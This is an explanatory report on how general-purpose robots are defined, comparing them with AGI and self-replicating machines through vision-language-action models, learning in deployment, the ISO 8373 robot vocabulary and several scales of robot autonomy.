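# General-purpose robots: how they are defined, and how they differ from AGI and self-replicating machines

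## What the three terms mean

A general-purpose robot is a machine that does many kinds of physical work, some of it in unfamiliar places, and learns new tasks. For example, a household robot might wash up in one family's kitchen, fold laundry in another's, and learn a new chore from a few demonstrations. People often confuse general-purpose robots with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and self-replicating machines. AGI is an AI with the breadth and skill of human thinking. It might draft a contract, find the fault in a computer program and teach itself bookkeeping, without touching any objects. A self-replicating machine is a machine, or a set of machines, that makes working copies of itself that can also replicate. The mathematician John von Neumann outlined one in lectures in 1948 and 1949. His imaginary machine takes parts from a stockroom, follows a program on a memory tape to assemble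 a second machine, and then copies the tape into it.

A general-purpose robot is defined by the range of physical work it can do, AGI by the range of its thought, and a self-replicating machine by whether it produces copies of itself. A system can have one of these properties without the others. A chatbot has no body, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI systems, which include chatbots, as software programmes. Most definitions of AGI do not require a body either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a 2023 account by Morris and colleagues, in which physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required for it. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* identifies generality as the distinguishing property of AGI and adds that there is no agreed test for whether a system has reached it.

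A factory needs no general skill to make robots. A line of fixed arms, each repeating one weld or tightening one screw, could build humanoid (roughly human-shaped) robots even though none of the arms could fold a towel. The line also would not count as self-replicating, because it makes robots, not another line. Machine tools come closer to self-replication, since about a dozen different ones can together make nearly all of their own parts, but people still program them and assemble the parts.

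A robot that does every chore in a house still cannot copy itself. It would need motors, chips, refined metal and many other things to do so. Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of these needs that a replicating system can supply on its own. A household robot's closure is close to zero.

Popular accounts conflate the terms. An article in the Hindustan Times presents general-purpose robots, "usually, but not always, humanoid in form", as AGI moved from the screen into the real world. It also reports a forecast by Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, that a robot able to assemble its own siblings is less than two years away. Even if he is right, assembling a sibling from delivered parts is a narrower task than replicating from raw materials, and a robot could do it while failing at most office work.

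### From camera image to movement

An older industrial robot repeats motions that an engineer wrote out in advance. A learned robot works in a loop. Its cameras take a picture, and a person supplies an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". A learned program, the policy, turns the two into the next few movements. The motors carry those out, the cameras take a new picture, and the loop starts again. In the notation of Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, the policy is

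$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, and $q_t$ for the robot's readings of its own posture, such as its joint angles. Given these, the policy $\pi$ assigns probabilities to possible actions $A_t$, and the robot executes one that the policy generates. $A_t$ is usually a "chunk", a short run of future movements.

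Chunks matter because large networks are slow. π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a desktop graphics card. The robots it controls accept up to 50 commands a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. If the model had to run again for every command, the arm would be idle most of the time.

π0 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Developers seldom train one from nothing. They start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from web pages and pictures to describe images and answer questions about them, and train it further until it produces movements. The term arrived in 2023 with Google's RT-2. Its builders wrote robot actions as pieces of text, so that the network could output a movement in the same way as it outputs a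 word, and they trained it on web data and robot recordings together.

Knowledge from the web carries over to physical work in part, as hoped. When Physical Intelligence tested which data had helped π0.5, a successor of π0, it found that web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot recordings. Kadam and Parsa note that the effect of web data on overall task success was not statistically significant. Recordings from other robots and other rooms mattered most in homes the model had never seen.

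The term is slightly imprecise. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reserves it for systems that generate control commands directly, and excludes those in which a language model only selects from a set of ready-made skills. Kadam and Parsa make a similar distinction about Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a general model that controls robot arms by writing and running code.

A policy learns most of its skill from demonstrations. *LA4VLA* (2026) describes a demonstration as containing visual observations, a sequence of actions and an instruction that states the goal. In training, the network receives a recorded image with its instruction and predicts an action. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the difference between the predicted action and the recorded one. After enough rounds, the network produces sensible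 movements for scenes that resemble the recorded ones.

Developers collect training data through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely in real time, for instance with virtual-reality hand controllers. The computer stores each image with the action that a competent person chose for it. This method is laborious. π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, roughly five years of full-time work for one person, and LingBot-VLA, a 2026 model, learned from about 20,000. According to the Hindustan Times, the Shanghai firm AgiBot keeps a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" for this purpose, including a mock convenience store. Developers now also use cheaper data. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, for example, learned partly from 20,000 hours of first-person video, which shows what people's hands do but contains no robot commands.

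More hours of demonstrations do not easily show a robot what to do when a task goes wrong. People who demonstrate a task tend to do it well, so the recordings seldom include a half-dropped towel or a jammed lid. A policy's own small errors lead it into such states, as *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out, and it then has few examples to imitate.

### Three meanings of "learning in deployment"

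That gap is one reason to let a robot keep learning once it is at work. *Embodied lifelong learning for decision making* (Mendez Mendez, 2023) adds that no amount of training beforehand stays sufficient, because people buy new appliances and move the furniture, and the robot's own motors wear. Most humanoids do not keep learning, however, because developers typically train their policies in advance and then freeze them, according to the survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026). "Learning in deployment" can also mean three quite different things.

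It can mean that robots send recordings of their work back to the developer, who retrains the policy on other computers and sends the new version to all of them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a trial of this with up to 96 robots. They started with a policy already trained on human demonstrations and corrections. Each robot then worked on its own, while human operators marked every attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. The training program took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before each failure, searched the successful attempts for similar stretches, and trained the policy more heavily on those stretches. A robot that fumbled a box could thus benefit from another robot's recovery from a similar position.

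On one task, packaging a phone, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, over 120 trials on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. This is strong evidence that pooled experience makes a familiar task more reliable. It provides little evidence about new tasks, since people had demonstrated all five of the tested tasks beforehand. Pooling appeals to companies because the data grow with the number of robots at work, a cycle that *Learning While Deploying* (2026) calls a data flywheel.

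Learning in deployment can also mean that the weights change on the robot itself. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, tried this on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged walking robot. They fixed weight plates to its two left lower legs, a load its policy had never met in training, and let the on-board computer adjust the policy for four minutes while the robot walked. Nobody graded its steps. The guidance came from a critic, a second network from the original training that estimates how well a given action will turn out. The program adjusted the policy's weights to reduce

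$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\,Q(o_i,a_i) + \lambda\, H\big(Z(o_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $B$ is the number of remembered situations in one round of adjustment, and $Q(o_i,a_i)$ is the critic's estimate for the policy's action $a_i$ in situation $o_i$. Reducing $\mathcal{L}$ therefore pushes the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. A critic can be badly wrong about conditions it has never met, which is the reason for the second term. $Z$ is the critic's full spread of predicted outcomes, $H$ measures how wide that spread is, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts, so the policy gains less from chasing a single overconfident estimate.

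The robot's mean score for keeping to a commanded speed rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150, with some gain on each of the five commands tested. This improvement is modest, and the policy only had to control walking. Doing the same with an entire VLA takes a lot of computing power and, as *Rho* (2026) warns, may alter abilities the model gained in pretraining.

Some systems fall between these two arrangements. Gu and colleagues used a separate learning program to update the policy during the work session. The program trained on the robot's successful attempts and the moments when a person took over, and it sent the robot an updated policy between attempts. A session took under an hour per task. The weights changed off the robot, so this is retraining, but much faster than usual. The resulting policy did about as well as one the team trained after a comparable session, which suggests that the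 method saved time but did not improve quality.

Finally, a robot can adapt through memory, without any change to its network's weights. Only the information given to the network changes, such as a demonstration, a correction or a record of earlier attempts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this approach in *In-Context Learning for Robots*. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, tested it by connecting GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to a two-armed robot. They gave it three attempts at each of 12 tasks, such as sorting rubbish from toiletries. Astra succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts without any record of its previous moves, and in 19 with a running record of what the cameras had shown, what it had done and what had resulted. Adding a planner and a store of written lessons that carried over between attempts raised the total to 23.

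The jump from 2 to 19 is far too large to put down to luck, but the step from 19 to 23 could be luck. A smaller test does suggest that the lessons help. On three of the tasks, the full system succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts, compared with 3 of 9 without the lessons. Memory does not help every model. On three tasks that involved picking up small objects, Astra went from 0 of 9 to 8 of 9 with the running record, while OpenAI's older Sol 5.6 went from 1 of 9 to 0. The experiment also shows how loosely a model and a body can be joined, since engineers can connect a chatbot, which has no body of its own, to a robot.

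It is often hard to tell from a robot's behaviour which kind of learning has taken place. Huang and colleagues suggest checking whether the improvement disappears when someone clears the robot's memory, which would mean it was stored there, or when someone restores the old weights, which would mean it came from training.

### A working definition

In the rest of this report, "general-purpose robot" means a machine that does many kinds of physical work, including in unfamiliar places, and learns new tasks without anyone rebuilding it or reprogramming it line by line. The learning may take place at the developer, on the robot or in its memory. The robot can have any body shape, such as a humanoid or two arms on a wheeled base. A welding robot that an engineer must reprogram for each new car model does not qualify. The definition sets no minimum number of kinds of work, so a robot can be more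 or less general-purpose.

There is no agreed definition. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses "generalist robot" to mean an embodied AI system that takes in a task instruction and readings from several kinds of sensor and changes things in the world. The robot doesn't have to learn or be able to do any particular number of tasks. Read literally, this would include a vacuum cleaner with a camera, a bump sensor and voice control, although the paper's examples (cooking, car repair, care of the sick) show that something much broader is meant. Leaving out learning makes sense in a paper about hazards, because a robot that can do many things is dangerous in many ways whether or not it is still learning. But learning seems worth keeping in a definition meant to distinguish general-purpose robots from merely well-equipped ones.

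Even the word "robot" has no agreed definition. An international standard defines it officially, but a participant in the discussion behind Robohub's *Why is it so difficult to define robot* concluded that the word can be defined only for a particular field and stage of technology. Once a machine has an established role, people stop calling it a robot and call it a vacuum cleaner or a car.

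## The ISO vocabulary and the missing general-purpose robot

The official definition of a robot is in ISO 8373, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains to keep terms consistent across its robotics standards. The current edition is *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021). ISO has drafted a replacement, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), dated 11 December 2025. Voting on it closed on 1 May 2026, and ISO lists it as a draft. The draft has no entry for general-purpose robots.

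### The definition, phrase by phrase

Both versions define a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning", and almost every word of that definition narrows what counts as a robot.

A mechanism has moving parts, so neither a chatbot nor an AGI running in a data centre would be a robot. "Actuated" means that actuators, such as electric motors or hydraulic pistons, move the mechanism. An exoskeleton moved only by its wearer's muscles is therefore not a robot.

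"Programmed" covers two kinds of program in the draft. A task program is a set of instructions for one job, such as a list of points to weld. A control program is built into the robot and defines what it can do and how it responds. On a welding arm, the control program calculates how to turn each joint so the tool travels from one listed point to the next.

The definition requires only one of "locomotion, manipulation or positioning". A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies because it drives itself around, even though it cannot grasp objects. A washing machine also follows a program and has a motor, but it arguably does none of the three.

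That leaves autonomy, which ISO defines as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". ISO sets no minimum degree of autonomy. In a note, it suggests judging the degree by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people, so even an arm that only adjusts its grip by touch has some autonomy.

A purely teleoperated arm has no autonomy. In a nuclear plant, for example, an operator behind a wall looks at the scene and chooses every movement, and the arm only copies the operator's hand movements. ISO calls such a machine a "robotic device", meaning one built with robotic technology that lacks some characteristic of a robot. The standard's examples include a "teleoperated remote manipulator".

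A machine that can work alone can still be a robot if it also has remote control. ISO defines teleoperation as control of a robot's motion, and notes that a mobile robot can have remote control as well as autonomous operation. Because autonomy is an ability, a humanoid that can load a dishwasher by itself is presumably still a robot while a person steers it through a harder chore. The same humanoid would be a device if it could do nothing without a person at the controls.

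### Reprogrammable is not general-purpose

ISO classifies robots by build, as manipulators (chains of jointed or sliding segments, usually an arm and a wrist), mobile platforms, wearable robots or combinations of these. It also classifies them by intended use, as industrial, service or medical.

An industrial robot is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator", programmable in three or more axes (directions of movement) and used for automation in an industrial environment. The draft changes "manipulator" to "manipulator(s)", which allows for two-armed machines. A service robot "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment" in personal or professional use. ISO's examples include cooking, cleaning, carrying things, inspection and surveillance.

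"Multipurpose" does not mean the same as "general-purpose", though manufacturers sometimes use the words interchangeably. Agility Robotics applies both to its humanoid, Digit, in a single sentence. A car-factory arm is multipurpose only in the sense that it can weld this year and spray paint next year, once someone has changed its tool and written a new task program. Each new purpose takes an engineer's time. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024) notes that even an industrial robot's repetitive motions require extensive manual engineering.

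A general-purpose robot, by contrast, has to work out the movements for a new job itself. The draft doesn't define "reprogrammable" or "multipurpose", so it doesn't help distinguish the two.

Sorting by intended use causes a more practical problem, because the safety rules follow the categories. If a humanoid folds laundry in a home and its owner then hires it out to load a machine in a factory, it would change from a service robot to an industrial one without any change to its parts or software. ISO has separate safety standards for industrial robots and for service robots, and is revising the latter. A manufacturer could still certify a general-purpose robot by declaring both uses and meeting both standards, but it would have to list the robot's uses in advance.

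### Where does learning fit?

The draft's index has no entry for learning, artificial intelligence or policies. The closest term is "teach programming", in which a person shows a robot a task by moving its arm by hand or using a hand-held controller. The definition also allows programming "using algorithm(s) with sensor data", which could describe training on recorded demonstrations. However, teach programming produces a task program, which covers one specific task, while a vision-language-action model can cover hundreds.

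Such a model fits the draft's other category, the control program, better. The instruction "put the cup in the sink" defines the job, so it plays roughly the part of the task program. The policy determines the robot's abilities and responses, which is how ISO describes a control program. But according to a note to that entry, the control program usually exists before installation, and only the manufacturer can modify it afterwards.

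Some robots that learn fit this note easily. When the manufacturer retrains a robot's policy on recordings from its customers, it modifies the control program. This is an ordinary software update, even if it happens every week.

When the policy's weights change on the robot, as they did on the four-legged robot that adapted to loads on its legs, nobody at the manufacturer makes the modification. Saying that the manufacturer made every later change indirectly, by writing the learning program, uses the word "modified" very loosely, because the manufacturer may not know what the robot has learned, or even that it has learned anything.

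Learning through memory is harder to classify. The weights do not change, so in one sense neither does the control program. Yet a written lesson such as "this drawer sticks, pull harder" changes how the robot responds, and it may apply to many tasks. The lesson is neither a task program that a person prepared nor part of the original control program.

The note fits worst when a company other than the robot's maker supplies the policy. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets developers upload data from their own robots, fine-tune a model (train it further on those data) on the company's computers, and run the result over the internet. The robot's maker need not take part. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal for the industry* contrasts this with Figure, a humanoid maker that has so far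 talked only about selling its hardware and software together. The ISO note could still be accurate for a Figure robot, but when an arm runs on a rented model, both the customer and the model's developer can change what it does.

These changes can be substantial. Weave Robotics, a customer of Physical Intelligence, has laundry-folding robots at work in San Francisco. When Physical Intelligence (2026) included data from these robots in the early training of its π0.6 model, repeated missed grasps per load fell by 42% and human interventions fell by 50%.

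A learning robot still counts as a robot under ISO 8373, because the definition requires a program but does not require that a person wrote it by hand. The note describes how people run factory arms, and the committee could add learned policies to it. In the 2021 text, the operator starts, monitors and stops the robot. In the draft, the operator also makes "parameter and program changes", but this still leaves out changes that come from the robot's own experience.

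A study group at the engineering association IEEE has gone further than ISO and proposed a five-level scale of "applied learning". *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) offers the scale as an example for future committees. At level 0, a robot follows pre-programmed logic. At level 1, it uses trained models for specific jobs, such as recognising objects, but engineers still code its behaviour explicitly. At level 2, a policy trained beforehand plans the robot's actions and conventional software carries them out. At level 3, the planning policy keeps learning during operation. Level 4 is "end-to-end learning", or at least a continuously learning policy that governs everything the robot does.

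The scale combines how much of the behaviour comes from learning with whether the learning continues, and these would be better kept separate. A frozen vision-language-action model, for example, relies on learning more heavily than level 2 describes, but does not fit level 3 because it has stopped learning. Whether it reaches level 4 depends on what "end-to-end learning" means.

### Four attempts at a definition

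In April 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out research and audits for Congress, published *On the Horizon*. The report describes general-purpose robots as "flexible, reasoning machines" that can do many different tasks in real-world settings. GAO expects that they will also adapt to tasks they weren't programmed for, if progress continues as it has. The summary on GAO's website replaces "reasoning" with "adaptable" and describes the machines as "potentially learning new tasks". Neither version requires a robot to learn new tasks to count as general-purpose.

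Geordie Rose, co-founder of the robot maker Sanctuary AI, sets a much higher standard. In Sanctuary AI's *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*, he defines a general-purpose robot as one that "can do any work a person might be reasonably expected to do". This means any job in the economy, and the examples include nurse, truck driver and aerospace engineer.

Physical Intelligence looks for generality in the software and does not define a general-purpose robot. When it introduced π0, the company said it aims to build models that "can control any robot to perform any task".

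GAO and Rose both compare robots with computers, which suggests a fourth definition, that a general-purpose robot is one body that can take on many jobs when its software changes. Some early computers did only one job, such as calculating the paths of bombs. According to Rose, the first general-purpose processors were worse at any particular calculation than a dedicated machine would have been, but they succeeded because people wanted one machine for many purposes. Rose's father, for example, bought a home computer for spreadsheets, and Rose played a game on it.

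The table applies these definitions to three machines. One is a hypothetical household humanoid that can do thirty chores in most homes and learn more from demonstrations.

| Definition | Robot vacuum cleaner | Reprogrammable welding arm | Household humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | No | Probably not, but the wording is loose | Yes, and it would be even if it never learned |
| Sanctuary AI | No | No | No |
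| Physical Intelligence (the model only) | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Computer analogy | No | Yes | Yes |

The computer analogy is weak because a computer is general-purpose in that people can write new programs for it, and they can do the same for the welding arm. By that standard, factories have had general-purpose robots for decades. Any ordinary computer can also run any other's calculations if it has enough time and memory, but no software will let an arm lift more than its motors can bear. Rose acknowledges another difference, that a computer works in an orderly, engineered world while a general-purpose robot has to cope with disorder. A factory can arrange everything around a special-purpose robot so that the same parts arrive in the same places all day.

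GAO's definition is better at excluding the arm, because it requires reasoning and work in real-world environments. The version on GAO's website is weaker, since an arm with a rack of tools and fifty stored programs is arguably a flexible machine with a wide range of tasks. That arm still couldn't do a fifty-first task until an engineer programmed it. Requiring the ability to learn would exclude it, along with a humanoid that has a long but fixed list of chores.

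Rose's definition, by contrast, is too strict. It excludes a robot that could cook, clean and mend things in any home but could not design an aircraft. Rose accepts that a machine able to do every job needs human-like intelligence as well as a human-like body, so the definition amounts to AGI with a body. Rose also argues that the bodies are ready, because prototypes already do real work when a human pilots them. But if these prototypes can do nothing without the pilot, they are robotic devices in ISO's terms, and their versatility comes largely from the pilot.

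Physical Intelligence's approach has the best experimental support. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7, a model from April 2026, folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. It succeeded 80% of the time, although the company had collected no folding data on that robot. According to Physical Intelligence, experienced human operators did about as well on their first try at the task with the same arms. So a model can perform a skill on a robot that was not used to teach it that skill, and ordinary factory hardware can do household work.

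But a robot that runs a general model is not necessarily general-purpose, because its body or the job it is deployed to do may limit it. A vacuum cleaner running such a model would still have only wheels and suction. Weave's laundromat robots have two arms and a generalist model, but their job is to fold clothes. Another customer, Ultra, uses the model to pack warehouse orders.

It can also be hard to tell whether a robot has done anything new. π0.7 could load a sweet potato into an air fryer when a person coached it through the steps, and Physical Intelligence presented this as a new combination of old skills. Its team had found only two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset. The Decoder looked at the public footage and found an arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task. The company concedes that, with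 so much training data, it is hard to be certain which tasks are new. This difficulty applies to any definition that requires new tasks, including the working definition in the previous section.

### Does it need to look human?

Semafor's *Robots get better at handling unpredictability* (2026) presents general-purpose robotics as the stage where "humanoids can accomplish more than repetitive, pre-programmed tasks". Rose thinks a general-purpose robot must have a human form, and Prather and Keller's study group describes humanoids as general-purpose "by their nature". The usual reason, a sensible one, is that people built stairs, door handles and screwdrivers for human bodies, so a robot with a similar body can use them as they are.

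It is less clear how much of the body this argument requires. Rose claims, without giving a source, that 98.6% of all work needs precise hands. Even if the figure is right, it is a reason to build good hands, but not a head or legs. π0's robot training data came from single arms, pairs of arms, and arms on wheeled bases.

Legs also have drawbacks. GAO says that a body with two rigid legs may need very complex software to handle rough ground, and that a different design can make the problem easier. Its example is GOAT, an experimental robot that changes shape to roll downhill as a ball or drive on flat ground. Legged robots can also fall on people. The average humanoid in a database that Prather and Keller use is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and a two-legged robot that loses power is likely to collapse onto whatever is beneath it. ISO's committee is writing a safety standard for this hazard.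 Its title refers to "dynamically stable" robots, "legged, wheeled, or other", which would include two-wheeled robots that have to balance and can also fall over.

"Humanoid" is also hard to define. ISO requires "body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human", and the draft adds that moving includes travelling on the lower limbs. Read strictly, this excludes a wheeled robot with a human-like upper body, which the IEEE group counts as a humanoid. The group's chapter on classification offers no definition and instead recommends sorting all robots by what they can do and where they work. That seems right for general-purpose robots too. A human shape may help a robot reach high shelves or climb stairs, but a humanoid that only repeats a scripted dance is not general-purpose.

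## Scales of robot autonomy: the SemiAnalysis levels and their rivals

ISO requires a robot to have some autonomy but does not divide autonomy into levels. Other groups do, but they grade different things, so the same robot can rank near the top of one scale and at the bottom of another. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, grades robots by the tasks they can do profitably. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, grades them by how much of the planning their software does. Two academic scales measure the range of a robot's tasks and the strength of the case for trusting it.

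### The driving levels

Scales of automation are older than self-driving cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation. The usual model today comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines six levels based on who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong (the "fallback").

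At SAE Level 0, a person drives. At Level 1, the car helps with speed or steering, as adaptive cruise control does. At Level 2, it handles both, for instance in a motorway traffic jam. The driver must still keep watching and be ready to take control at any time, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION*. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under limited conditions and hands control back when it can't continue. A Level 4 car also handles its own fallback within those conditions, so nobody has to stand by to take over. A Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could, according to EVKX's *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*.

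SAE applies the level to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can be at Level 1 on one trip and Level 3 on the next. The level also depends on the role the designers gave the driver, so someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver and is being negligent.

These levels work because driving is one task. SAE can list what it includes, and each level specifies how much of it the system does. No such list exists for a household robot, which might fold towels unaided, need supervision near the hob and be unable to iron. If SAE's rule about features applied to chores, the robot would have a separate level for each. The driving levels also don't measure breadth, since a car at any level only drives. A robot that learns a second chore becomes more general even if it needs as much supervision as before.

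Robots are also harder to stop safely than cars. A car in trouble can usually pull over, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a robot has no response that is safe in every situation. A robot that freezes while supporting a person or keeping its balance may cause an injury. The paper calls the comparison with driving informative but incomplete, partly because robots also have to interpret open-ended instructions and touch objects whose properties they don't know.

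Finally, the driving levels assume that the machine can perceive its surroundings, since no car can drive on public roads without reacting to them. A welding arm can work without seeing anything, because engineers have fixed the position of every part. It does the whole task, and it stops if someone breaks the light beam at the entrance to its cell. The arm would arguably reach Level 4 if it were judged only by who does the task and who handles faults, even though it is one of the least autonomous robots.

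### The SemiAnalysis levels

Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, published the SemiAnalysis scale in July 2025. It has five levels.

| Level | What the robot can do | Status in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Scripted motion | Repeat programmed motions in surroundings that engineers have prepared | Standard in car and electronics factories |
| 1: Intelligent pick and place | Recognise items lying in various positions and pick them up | In use for sorting parcels, and spreading to other warehouse work |
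| 2: Autonomous mobility | Find its way through unprepared places, including over rough ground | Early production, mostly for inspection |
| 3: Low-skill manipulation | Do simple handling jobs, such as folding towels or moving bins | Early pilots |
| 4: Force-dependent tasks | Do delicate work by feel, such as finding a phone in a pocket | Research |

The levels rise along two axes, agency (the ability to perceive a scene, reason about it and plan) and dexterity (skill in moving and handling things). Level 1 adds some dexterity, because the robot can adjust its grasp to the item. The big gain in agency comes at Level 2, when the robot can follow an instruction such as "go to the stairs past the ladder" in an unfamiliar place. Levels 3 and 4 mostly add dexterity.

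The boundaries between levels depend on commercial viability. A robot has to do a task reliably, and then fast enough to justify its cost, which is much harder than doing it in a demonstration. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the example of the warehouse arms of 2015 to 2022, some of which eventually picked items successfully 99% of the time. But a failed pick often meant that a person had to pause the line and fix the problem, which took about six minutes on average. At 500 picks an hour, a 99% success rate means five failures an hour. If each one stopped the line for six minutes, the line would stand still half the time. At 99.99%, there would be one failure every 20 hours.

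The details of the job matter just as much, even within Level 1. For one Level 1 job, picking a wide mix of online orders in a warehouse, Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 11 robots did the work of 9 people, and that a robot's pick took three and a half years to become cheaper than a person's. For another, handling parcels, 10 robots did the work of 23 people and became cheaper after about a year. Parcels are heavier, which tires people, and more uniform, which lets a robot try again.

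Level 3 has similar limits. The early pilots involved tasks that had a wide margin for error and little or no time pressure, and that the robot could fail harmlessly and try again. The robots also had almost no sense of force or weight. Folding hotel towels overnight fits within these limits, but twisting the cap off an unfamiliar bottle does not.

Robots don't have to reach the levels in order, although the article describes each level as building on the ones before it. A pair of arms bolted to a table can fold laundry, which is Level 3 work, without the mobility of Level 2. Factory arms at Level 0 have tightened screws for decades, although starting a screw on the correct threads is one of the article's examples of a Level 4 task. They can do this because engineers keep the screw and the hole in known positions. Even a FANUC plant in Japan where robots reportedly build a new robot every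 80 seconds is at Level 0. The levels therefore seem to indicate how difficult a task is in ordinary surroundings better than they indicate how sophisticated a robot is.

### What has changed since July 2025

Robots have since advanced at every level above 0. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain reviewed 14 tasks for the research institute Epoch AI in *Where Autonomy Works*. They found that navigation was the most mature ability. Robots were already delivering food, carrying goods around warehouses and inspecting infrastructure commercially. They explain that navigation requires less precision, since a robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking was also in full commercial use, and roboticists they interviewed put its reliability above 99%, possibly at 99.9%.

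Level 3 has moved from early pilots to paid work, at least for simple and uniform items. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed quality checks. In November 2026, the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik announced a plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, though this depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Homes are harder for robots, and Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household trials in unfamiliar homes, according to Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026).

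"Research" is still a fair description of most of Level 4. Physical Intelligence's robots have unlocked a door with a key, but they took about five times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain put the robots' average success rate on a set of similarly hard tasks at around 52%, and found no evidence that the skill carried over to other locks. At least one likely exception is at the battery maker CATL, where humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability. That looks like force-dependent work in production, although it is a single task in a controlled factory.

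SemiAnalysis's own later work exposes a problem with the name "levels of autonomy". *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, June 2026) estimated that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree shipped up to about 250 humanoids into industry pilots and deployments in 2025. Most such robots still rely on teleoperation. The article also calculates the cost of using Unitree's G1 to move 2 to 4 kg warehouse bins. The G1 has to cool down for 5 to 10 minutes after every 10 to 15 minutes of work. Even if a person controls it the whole time and it lasts only two years with no resale value, it costs less than a human worker at $30 an hour.

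If this estimate is right, a robot can be commercially viable at a Level 3 task with no autonomy at all. SemiAnalysis expects teleoperation to fade as the software improves, and it may well be right. For now, though, a humanoid's commercial viability is weak evidence of how much it does by itself.

### Who does the planning?

FAI's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) concentrates on the software and leaves out profitability. It starts by defining a motion as a single physical movement, such as turning the wrist; an action as a sequence of motions that accomplishes something, such as picking up a plate; and a task as a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, such as loading a dishwasher. Motion planning breaks an action into motions, and action planning breaks a task into actions.

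FAI then sorts control systems into three tiers:

- In a non-autonomous system, a person does both kinds of planning, either in advance by writing a script or in real time by teleoperation.
- In a low-autonomy system, the software plans the motions and adapts them to what the sensors detect, but it can only choose among sequences of actions that someone specified beforehand. Examples include a picking arm with a camera and a wheeled warehouse robot that steers around obstacles.
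- In a high-autonomy system, the software plans the actions too. FAI's example is a robot that a person tells to "load the dishwasher" and that works out which items to pick up and where in the rack to put them.

Scripted and teleoperated robots share a tier because a person decides every motion in both cases, even though only the teleoperated robot has someone constantly at the controls. The tiers measure how many decisions the software makes, whereas the driving levels measure how much a person has to do while the machine runs.

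FAI wrote the tiers as draft definitions for legislators to copy into bills. ISO's definition of a robot excludes a teleoperated arm that only copies an operator's hand. FAI's definition requires only a programmable, powered machine that handles things or moves along the ground, so the arm can count as a robot with a non-autonomous control system. This seems the better choice for a law about physical danger, because a heavy arm can crush a hand whoever is steering it.

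The boundary between the lower two tiers and the top one is unclear because it depends on what counts as a single action. A policy that can only fold towels has low autonomy if folding a towel is one action, since the policy is then planning motions, but high autonomy if folding is a task made up of gripping, shaking out and creasing. A vision-language-action model may go from camera image to movement without any separate planning stage that a court could examine. FAI's draft helps somewhat by also requiring a high-autonomy system to decide for itself which objects to interact with. A policy that folds whatever towel someone puts in front of it arguably fails that test.

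### How many kinds of task?

*Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) grades robots on five levels, mainly by the range of tasks they can do. The goal, "embodied AGI", is a robot that interacts in a human-like way and performs open-ended tasks as well as a person. The scale draws on the levels of driving automation and on earlier proposals for levels of AGI.

An L1 robot does a single task, such as grasping, and still works when the lighting or layout changes. An L2 robot breaks an instruction into simpler steps, but only within a fixed library of skills. An L3 robot handles very different kinds of task, though not reliably when a task is entirely new. An L4 robot does well on a broad range of tasks it has never encountered, and an L5 robot can meet most of people's daily needs.

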